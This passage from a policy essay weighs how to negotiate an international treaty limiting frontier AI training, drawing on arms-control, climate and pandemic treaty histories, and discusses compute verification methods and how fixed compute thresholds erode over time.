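The move was quick because the sponsors had a finished text that almost every state could accept, and because the report to the Assembly gave them an obvious next step. It also mattered that the objectors, Iran, North Korea and Syria, were not among the large exporters the treaty most needed, and that the United States voted yes.

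The need for consensus had already shaped the text by then. Only some of the treaty's rules cover ammunition, partly because of American objections. The concessions secured an American signature in September 2013, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would not join. Of the three large powers that abstained in 2013, China joined in 2020, while Russia and India remain outside. The treaty has been in force since December 2014 and has more than 110 parties.

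### The plastics talks and the rule nobody settled

Negotiators on plastic pollution had the kind of mandate that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons wanted. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN member states, agreed to start talks on a legally binding instrument covering the full life cycle of plastic, and hoped to finish by the end of 2024.

The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if every effort to reach consensus failed. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and several others objected to the voting rule. Delegates spent about two days on the dispute and ended it by recording that they disagreed. They kept using the draft rules provisionally, but anyone who called for a vote on the treaty would have had to win an argument about whether voting was allowed, which in practice gave every state a veto.

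More than 100 countries supported limits on plastic production at the session in Busan in late 2024. Oil-producing states refused, and the talks missed their deadline. Another session, in Geneva in August 2025, also ended without a text. In February 2026 delegates met for a single day to elect a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile. Nearly four years after receiving their mandate, they had not agreed on a treaty or a voting rule.

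The case shows that serious obstacles can remain after states agree on a mandate. States that don't want a treaty can accept a strong mandate and fight over procedure later, when few people are watching. A majority that wants the option to vote should write it into the mandate, before drafting starts and each delegation has worked out which rule suits it.

### Whether consensus keeps the major powers in the room

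Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps powerful states in negotiations and prevents countries with less at stake from outvoting them on national security. The history of the Arms Trade Treaty supports them, since the United States went from lone opponent to participant when the sponsors offered it a veto. Consensus bodies have also produced treaties that the great powers joined, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. The United States, Russia and China also accepted the most recent protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 2003, which requires the parties to a conflict to help clear unexploded munitions.

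The nuclear ban points the same way. Its sponsors chose a forum without vetoes, and none of the nuclear-armed states came.

A state that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join it, which weakens the argument that states need a consensus rule to protect them from being outvoted. The losing state still risks indirect pressure, for example from stigma or from allies. This risk would be greater if an AI treaty imposed trade penalties on outsiders. If the United States and China expected such a treaty, they would have some reason to insist on a veto.

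The cybercrime treaty weakens the defence more seriously. The General Assembly approved Russia's proposal in December 2019 by only 79 votes to 60, with the United States and the European Union's members voting against. In 2021 it allowed the negotiating committee to decide by a two-thirds vote once the chair had declared that efforts to reach agreement were exhausted. The United States had lost the vote on starting and could lose the vote on the text, but it took part throughout, evidently because it thought it could do more good by participating. Delegates settled nearly everything by agreement, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. The United States did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in October 2025, so taking part did not guarantee that it would join, but the same is true of the Arms Trade Treaty.

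The consensus bodies have also achieved much less since their successes. The CCW has adopted no protocol for 23 years. The Conference on Disarmament has not agreed on a treaty text since the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. When India blocked the nuclear test ban there in 1996, the ban's supporters took the text to the General Assembly. Relations between the major powers have deteriorated, which would slow any forum down. But the other states gained very little in Geneva by keeping Russia and the United States in the talks. Both delegations stayed to the end, and Russia used the time to remove wording it disliked.

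Consensus makes more sense for adopting a treaty than for opening talks. If a treaty cannot work without certain states, it is reasonable to keep negotiating until they agree to the text. A state needs much less protection when talks open, because it can still reject the resulting treaty. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty obtained their mandate to negotiate by a vote and accepted consensus only for the conference.

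### Ways round a consensus rule

States have got round a consensus rule in several ways, with quite different results for participation.

| Route | Example | Result | Who stayed away or outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a blocked text to the General Assembly | Arms Trade Treaty | Adopted in 2013, five days after the block | Russia and India; the United States signed but never ratified |
| Get a mandate from the Assembly and negotiate by majority rule | Nuclear ban treaty | Adopted in 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
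| Aim for consensus, with a two-thirds vote in reserve | Cybercrime convention | Adopted without a vote in 2024 | The United States took part but did not sign in 2025 |
| Leave the UN | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Adopted in 2008 | The United States, Russia and China |
| Declare consensus over an objection | Climate talks in Cancún | Decisions adopted in 2010 | Nobody; Bolivia protested but remained |

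The most direct way around the CCW is to negotiate outside the UN. When CCW members failed to agree on a mandate for cluster munitions in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The Mine Ban Treaty had started in much the same way. Both negotiations moved quickly because the states that would have slowed them down had little or no say in the result.

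An earlier example of holding a vote in reserve is the UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in 1973. Delegates agreed not to vote on any substantive matter until they had exhausted every effort at consensus, and they kept to this for over eight years. In 1982 the United States, which disliked the rules on seabed mining, demanded a vote, and the conference adopted the treaty over its opposition by 130 to 4. But outvoting a major power may only postpone the bargaining with it. Most industrial countries stayed out until negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994, and the United States has still not joined.

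A conference president can safely declare consensus over an objection only if the objecting country is weak. In Cancún, the Mexican president overruled Bolivia, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto, and Bolivia could do little about it. Two years later, in Doha, the Qatari president adopted decisions over Russia's protest. Russia responded at the next session, in June 2013, by blocking the agenda of one negotiating body for the full two weeks.

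The General Assembly is the obvious place to seek a mandate for negotiations on advanced AI, because neither the United States nor China can stop it from voting. Choosing the rule for adopting the treaty is harder. At present, offering the United States a consensus rule would gain the sponsors very little, since an administration that rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI would probably stay away from the conference or attend in order to block it. If a later American government offered to take part in return for a veto, the sponsors would have good reason to accept, because a limit on training would eventually need American consent. They could still protect themselves as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did, by fixing the conference's last day and requiring its president to report to the Assembly immediately afterwards. If one or two states then blocked adoption at the conference,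 the others could still vote on the text in the Assembly the following week.

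## Must verification be ready before talks begin?

After choosing a forum and a voting rule, sponsors have to decide whether to open talks before anyone can reliably check compliance. Some people think verification has to come first, because no government will seriously negotiate a limit that its rival could break in secret. Others expect governments to pay for inspectors and monitoring equipment only when they have an agreement to verify.

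*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that better verification gives governments more room to negotiate, as new ways of checking missiles did before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) asks countries to invest in hardware verification now so that the United States and China can make a deal later. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is more cautious, because verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

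Governments sometimes make promises that nobody can check. Trump and Xi did so in November when they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without providing for inspections. But the United States gave up little by joining, because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. A halt to frontier training would be a major sacrifice for both powers, and each would fear that the other could gain a decisive lead by cheating. They would want a way to check compliance before the limits took effect, though not necessarily before talks began.

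### What inspectors could check in 2026

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what the known chips are computing. The table lists the main methods. Its hardware ratings draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed twenty mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

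| Method | Readiness | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Possible soon | Chips that owners already have and do not declare |
| Data-centre inspection | Usable now | Undeclared sites; the purpose of a computation |
| Power monitoring | Usable now to find large sites; experimental for recognising training | Small sites and well-disguised work |
| Network monitoring | Early designs | Work inside the data centre, unless inspectors can reconstruct it |
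| Mechanisms built into chips | Years of development | Older chips; tampering by a capable state |
| Declarations by operators | Usable now | Whatever an operator leaves out or mislabels |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now, with legal protection | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to give the treaty's technical body a register of its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval before moving any chips. Software could also estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

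Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might still be unaccounted for. Investigators would have to find those by looking for the buildings that house them.

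The next table lists what reveals a site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft prohibits training. The times are extrapolated from the draft's estimate for sixteen chips and ignore the efficiency lost in large clusters.

| Size in H100-equivalents | What gives the site away | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
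| 100,000 | Enormous power use; difficult to conceal even with effort | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | About 12 days |
| 100 | Very little; it fits in a 12-metre container | About 4 months |
| 16 | Almost nothing | About 2 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site a tenth of that size might escape notice and could finish a prohibited training run in under two weeks. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which is hundreds of times smaller than satellites can reliably find. For clusters this small, inspectors would depend mostly on sales records, informants and the domestic police of the country concerned, whose government its rival would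 not trust.

### How well inspectors could tell what the chips are doing

Guarding a declared data centre is fairly simple. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate joint monitoring of its entrances as highly feasible within two years, since most sites already have fences and cameras. This would stop an operator from removing chips unnoticed, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

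Power use gives some indication of what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment with a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. A detector built only from recordings of permitted work caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the AI model was tiny by frontier standards, and the test did not include an operator who changed methods to evade the detector. The detector can also miss hidden training if an operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work.

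Verifying compliance with a treaty's compute threshold requires measuring how much computation took place, as well as recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why a power meter alone cannot establish this. The meter shows only the total energy used, which is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses, plus overheads such as cooling. If an operation can use anything from one to two units of energy, a reading of 100 units could mean anywhere from 50 to 100 operations.

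They define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity on its declared type of work. On Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone ruled out very little. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, reduced it to 0.059. If the fraction is similar on newer H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them could hide the work of about 5,900 chips, enough to reach the draft's prohibited limit in around two days. Inspectors would then need other evidence even at sites they already watched.

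Operators' own records could provide some of the verification. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, so that outsiders can see how much computation goes into making AI more capable. They do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check an operator's account against the record. So far the device is only a schematic design.

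Counters or licences built into the chips would be more direct. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips another four years. A government with a well-equipped laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would take a great deal of work. Ansari therefore recommends designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence, as it does on the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material.

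Some of the most useful information would come from people. The MIRI draft would oblige governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so foreign intelligence services might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But staff with security clearances would risk prison by talking, and a small team might never have a defector.

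A government that suspects a violation could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The draft allows up to twenty a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours, although the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined data on 33 arms control treaties and noted that governments have tended not to request challenge inspections of states protected by a great power. They suggest that unusual readings should trigger an inspection automatically. They also expect hiring to be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 or more.

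None of these methods would help much with AI systems that already exist. It is easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues said that existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment looks much less safe after a year in which AI has taken over a good deal of AI research.

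### Starting with the chips switched off

Scher and colleagues call research on AI verification "nascent", yet they wrote a treaty that could begin without better tools. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off, which is much easier. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, also concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen.

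This weakens the claim that a treaty has to wait for verification technology. When verification is poor, governments have to shut down useful services along with dangerous training, and most would find that far too great a sacrifice at present. But they would have to shut down less as the tools improve, and negotiators could agree in advance which tools would let which data centres reopen. The switch-off rule does nothing about hidden chips, so the parties would still have to accept some risk from them.

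Waiting for mature verification tools could take a long time. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after about five years of serious effort. If chip makers started today on the mechanisms Ansari describes, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip makers have little reason to start, since customers rarely ask for chips that report their activity to foreign inspectors. A negotiation clearly heading towards limits would give chip makers a reason to begin this work.

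### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons broke down partly over whether control or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would send inspectors, and no state could veto the penalties for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

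Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls afterwards. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The plan went no further, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949.

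Only the United States had the bomb, so better instruments would not have settled this. Baruch's sequence would have let it keep its monopoly while foreign inspectors examined Soviet territory, whereas Gromyko's would have required it to give up the monopoly on trust. Stalin was already building a bomb and may not have wanted any agreement that stopped him.

The United States and China both have large data centres, so they could declare their chips and stop training at the same time. But a similar quarrel could start if one side was well ahead. The United States might want inspectors inside Chinese data centres before it slowed down, and China might want American chip controls lifted before it let inspectors in. Negotiators would have to settle the order of these steps, because engineering work done before the talks could not settle it.

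### Two nuclear test bans

The nuclear powers brought scientists in early when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations on land. Political talks opened that October. In January 1959, American officials said that new data from underground tests showed the network would be worse at distinguishing earthquakes from explosions than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected the Americans of looking for a way out, and the two sides argued about inspections for the next four years.

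By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Soviet leaders also worried that inspectors would spy. The two governments never agreed on a number. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and then finished it in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow that July.

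The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each already detect from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since the two powers went on to conduct more than a thousand tests underground.

A ban on all tests took another 33 years. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts, which had no power to negotiate. Its members worked out how countries could exchange seismic data and tested the system in large trials, beginning in 1984. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held separate talks on a full ban from 1977 to 1980, without success. Multilateral negotiations opened only in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had stopped testing.

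The text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready by August 1996, and much of its monitoring system came from the experts' work. India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3. Eighteen years of preparation probably helped negotiators finish in under three years, but it had not persuaded governments to begin negotiating.

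The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it. Nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and has not voted on it since. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection. The monitoring network, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 337 facilities, has since detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

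### The protocol on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no verification. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

The parties then tried to add verification. In 1992 and 1993, government experts assessed 21 possible measures, such as inspections and declarations by laboratories, and concluded that some could be useful, especially in combination. Negotiations on a protocol began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

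In July the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that inspections would not reliably catch cheaters, and would expose biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. They added that no changes would make the draft acceptable. Some other governments also disliked parts of it, but the American decision ended the talks.

The technical argument had some force. A laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much the same equipment, and can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI has the same problem, because a single cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI training is easier to monitor than a fermenter because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories. But companies' secrets would be just as sensitive. Daley warns that each improvement in monitoring may also reveal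 more about what a rival is building, and better AI analysis of the same data makes this worse.

### When a lack of verification is a reason to wait

These cases do not show that one order is correct. Scientists did much of the verification work before multilateral talks on the full test ban began, but the timing of the talks depended on politics. In 1963, governments that wanted an agreement dropped the part they could not verify. In 2001, the United States rejected the whole draft, citing the weaknesses of inspection, and offered no binding alternative.

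The INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, supports the view that talks create verification, because negotiators worked out its inspections during the talks. The United States first demanded short-notice inspections almost anywhere. It dropped this demand when it looked as though the Soviet Union might accept, because American agencies and companies did not want to admit Soviet inspectors. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

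A government that is waiting for verification, like one that wants more trust first, should be able to say what would satisfy it. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, which at least gave them a difference to bargain over. If a government cannot name any standard, better technology probably won't persuade it to negotiate.

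For AI, the readiness of verification is a better guide to when obligations should start than to when talks should start. If governments spent five years on the technology and then negotiated for as long as they did on the full test ban, they would have a text in the second half of 2034. Doing both at once might save nearly three years. But they would risk repeating the failure of 2001 and setting the subject back for a long time, so it would help to know more about what works before drafting detailed inspection rules.

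### What a joint technical group could do without a mandate

Governments could find this out through a technical group like the one on seismic data, which worked for years before multilateral negotiations on a full test ban began. The US–China dialogue could set one up, as could the network of national testing institutes if China joined it. American and Chinese researchers have already started working on this informally. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop methods both trust.

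The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying frontier AI, though CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* notes that the brief does not represent the UN's official position. United Nations University has examined what multilateral bodies could do and how to overcome resistance. Neither body has run the verification trials that are still needed.

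The most useful thing a group could do is test whether engineers can hide training runs on a large cluster. Kimpson's experiment involved one chip, and a treaty would cover clusters of thousands. The group could rent a cluster in a neutral country, have American and Chinese engineers take turns trying to hide runs from each other, and publish how often they succeeded. Governments would then have error rates to argue about, much as they once argued about how reliably they could distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. They would still have to decide how much error to accept.

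The group could also agree on how to count different chips in H100-equivalents and what belongs in a declaration, then practise exchanging registers of fictional data centres. It could design monitoring devices that both sides' engineers could take apart, so that neither had to trust the other's hardware. One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe would need a data centre that both sides have verified, and a small one would be a sensible early project. The engineers could use ordinary models on the test cluster to avoid revealing what their own companies were building. They would still need exemptions from American export controls, and whether Washington granted them might be the first test of whether it was serious.

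Governments could also use such a group as an excuse to do nothing else. The seismic experts had worked for nearly eighteen years when multilateral negotiations opened. To reduce that risk, sponsors could ask for a first report within a year and for a list of the limits that inspectors could already verify. A coalition seeking a mandate from the General Assembly could then attach the list to its draft resolution, and opponents would have to say which limits they thought inspectors could not adequately verify.

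## Should the first treaty be narrow or comprehensive?

A list of limits that inspectors can already verify would also help sponsors decide how much to ask for in the mandate. Governments could probably agree on a narrow treaty sooner, but it might do little to reduce the danger. A comprehensive treaty could reduce it much more if enough states joined, though no government has proposed one so far.

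### Four possible subjects for a first mandate

The least demanding treaty would only require states to notify each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for this, but neither is required to use it. A treaty could require every party to report, and specify which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to do so. Governments concluded a convention of this kind on nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

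An AI developer is likely to know about an incident before its government does, and may prefer not to disclose it. Each party would therefore need a law requiring companies to report incidents to the government, as California already has. Even then, the treaty would not limit what anyone may build.

A second option is to ban a single act. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September with CeSIA and The Future Society, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set their own limits on it and judge their own compliance. The statement asks governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. It also asks them to open negotiations now, which goes further than the call led by Norway and Finland.

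A year earlier, CeSIA and The Future Society had helped coordinate the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for several limits at once. With three months left before the Call's deadline, they prioritized one of those limits.

A ban on one act would still need substantial oversight and enforcement. AI Safety Connect also asks for an authority that can enforce safety rules inside companies, and for auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find. The banned act would also be hard to define. AI systems already do much AI research, so negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement makes it acceptable. Requiring an engineer's approval would not ensure real involvement, because the engineer could approve every result without reading it.

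The third option is a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The organisation Bayer proposes would work this way, starting with a system for overseeing the development of human-level AI, some basic safety requirements and a plan for responding to an AI system that misbehaves. Members could later add optional protocols on other subjects. Bayer argued in July 2025 that governments would compromise more easily because the danger was distant. That argument is weaker now that several governments and developers treat the danger as close.

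The most ambitious option is a full halt. Miotti (2023) drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while at Conjecture. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a fuller successor, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
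| Lighter rules | From 10²¹ FLOP, under national regulation | From 10²² FLOP, with a report to an international agency beforehand |
| Enforcement | By each state, until the parties negotiate an agency | By an agency that the treaty creates |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites |
| Research into better methods | No restriction | Controlled or banned |

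Miotti's treaty was comprehensive in its prohibitions but left the hardest institutional question, who would enforce them, to later talks. The later draft specifies who would enforce its rules, but it would require states to accept much more at once. Its annotations say that separate treaties would probably cover different parts of it in practice, but advise against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already "clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

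### How the Council of Europe agreed on a treaty

The only binding treaty on AI is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the negotiations in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, partly from interviews with people involved.

In July 2019 the Council's ministers named AI as a priority, and that September they set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. The committee published a feasibility study, consulted more than 200 participants and set out possible elements of a legal framework. A second committee replaced it in January 2022, and that June, after almost three years of preparation, the ministers instructed the new committee to negotiate a binding text.

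The negotiation took another 21 months, though little happened in the first nine or so. The European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave it instructions, which they did in November 2022. It was also waiting for the EU to settle more of its AI Act, so that the two texts would not conflict.

All 46 member states had a vote. The United States and the European Commission, which spoke for the EU's 27 members, dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. China, India and Russia did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and business attended the plenary meetings, but governments excluded them from the drafting group.

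The main dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States said it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and American officials did not want to exempt companies openly from a human rights treaty. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the United States. Under the final text, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies that don't act for public bodies. If it doesn't, it must still address the risks from those companies and declare how it will do so.

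The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because this would have kept out governments, such as China's, that would not accept human rights limits on their security services. But the EU's members had just removed national security from the AI Act, and the Commission had no authority to negotiate on it. The United States gave way, and the convention exempts national security activities. It also excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems.

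Negotiators thus reached agreement by removing whatever an important participant could not accept. This was defensible for a human rights treaty, because public authorities cause much of the harm it addresses. The same exemptions would make a treaty on frontier AI ineffective, since private companies build the models and some of the most worrying uses are military or take place before release.

### What the convention has achieved so far

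The convention opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows no other ratification up to that point.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council. After May, at least four more signatories had to ratify, including three Council members, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen Council members outside the EU had signed, so the treaty will probably enter into force eventually, but four years after the mandate it did not yet bind anyone.

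The early declarations differ on how the obligations will apply to companies. Treaty Database records that Norway will apply them in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under Trump. The other negotiators had weakened the treaty to get that signature, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty had done a decade earlier, and may have gained little by doing so. American support probably made it easier to attract Canada and Japan, though, which signed in February 2025.

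Once the convention is in force, its parties will hold regular conferences and could adopt protocols. A protocol on frontier AI is conceivable, but its sponsors would first have to undo the exemptions. China would also have no seat at these conferences unless it joined the convention, which is a treaty on human rights and democracy.

### The climate treaties

Climate negotiators have followed the framework route the longest. The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990, and governments adopted the framework convention in May 1992. The convention contained no binding limits on emissions because the United States insisted on leaving them out, but it required states to report their emissions and meet every year. The US Senate approved it within five months.

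The first binding limits came with the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. The parties had agreed in advance to place no new duties on developing countries, and the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty on those terms. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After President Bush rejected it in 2001, it could not reach that figure without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. The limits applied from 2008, more than seventeen years after the original mandate.

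In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's emissions limits. Each state sets its own target and must report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. The agreement took effect in under eleven months. President Obama could join without Senate approval because the agreement added so little to existing American obligations, which also made it easy for President Trump to withdraw twice.

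Annual fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024. The framework convention can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because fossil fuels are central to every economy and the United States would probably not have joined a stricter treaty in 1992. The ozone treaties had the same two-stage design and reached binding limits in thirty months. A framework evidently gives governments a place to negotiate but doesn't make them willing to accept limits. Limiting frontier AI looks more like limiting fossil fuels than spray-can propellants in what states would have to give up.

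### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

Members of the World Health Organization tried to save the Pandemic Agreement by postponing its most difficult part. They decided in December 2021 to negotiate the treaty and adopted it in May 2025. They left to a later annex the system under which countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers provide vaccines and medicines in return. Developing countries want guaranteed supplies, while countries with large drug industries worry about what their companies would have to promise.

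The annex was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, according to the WHO. Negotiators met in eight rounds between July 2025 and 1 May 2026, according to dates listed by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. They did not finish, and the WHO (2026) reported that members had agreed to take more time.

Leaving the annex for later delays the whole Pandemic Agreement, because states cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex. Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement. The delay protects developing countries from having to share pathogens before they know what they will get in return. Sponsors of an AI treaty might be tempted to defer compute limits or access to chips in the same way, but the text they adopted would then lack those terms.

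### Treaty time and AI time

A limit on computation gets weaker while governments negotiate. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* allows a system that would have needed *L* × *r*ᵗ at the start. With the threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite, *r*ᵗ is 27 after three years, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to stay equally strict.

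If Miotti's limit had taken effect at the end of 2023, it would now allow a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at that time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the strongest public model of that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would therefore have ruled out training GPT-4 when it took effect, but three years later it would permit an equivalent model without any vote to relax it.

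The last column of this table applies the threefold rate to the time other treaties took. It shows how many times more computation a system allowed under a fixed limit would have needed on the day of the mandate.

| Treaty | Mandate | Text adopted | In force | Time from mandate | Weakening of a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate framework convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months | About 35 times |
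| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months | About 50,000 times |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months | About 220 times |
| Nuclear ban treaty | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 4 years 1 month | About 90 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | May 2024 | Not by mid-June 2026 | Over 4 years | More than 80 times |

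Even the quickest of these would be slow for AI, and it set no binding limits. The time before the mandate is extra.

The threefold rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT studied language models released up to 2023 and estimated that the necessary computation had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The current rate may well be higher, since AI systems now do part of the research. The next table therefore adds a faster, hypothetical rate.

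| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a fixed limit admits after three years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
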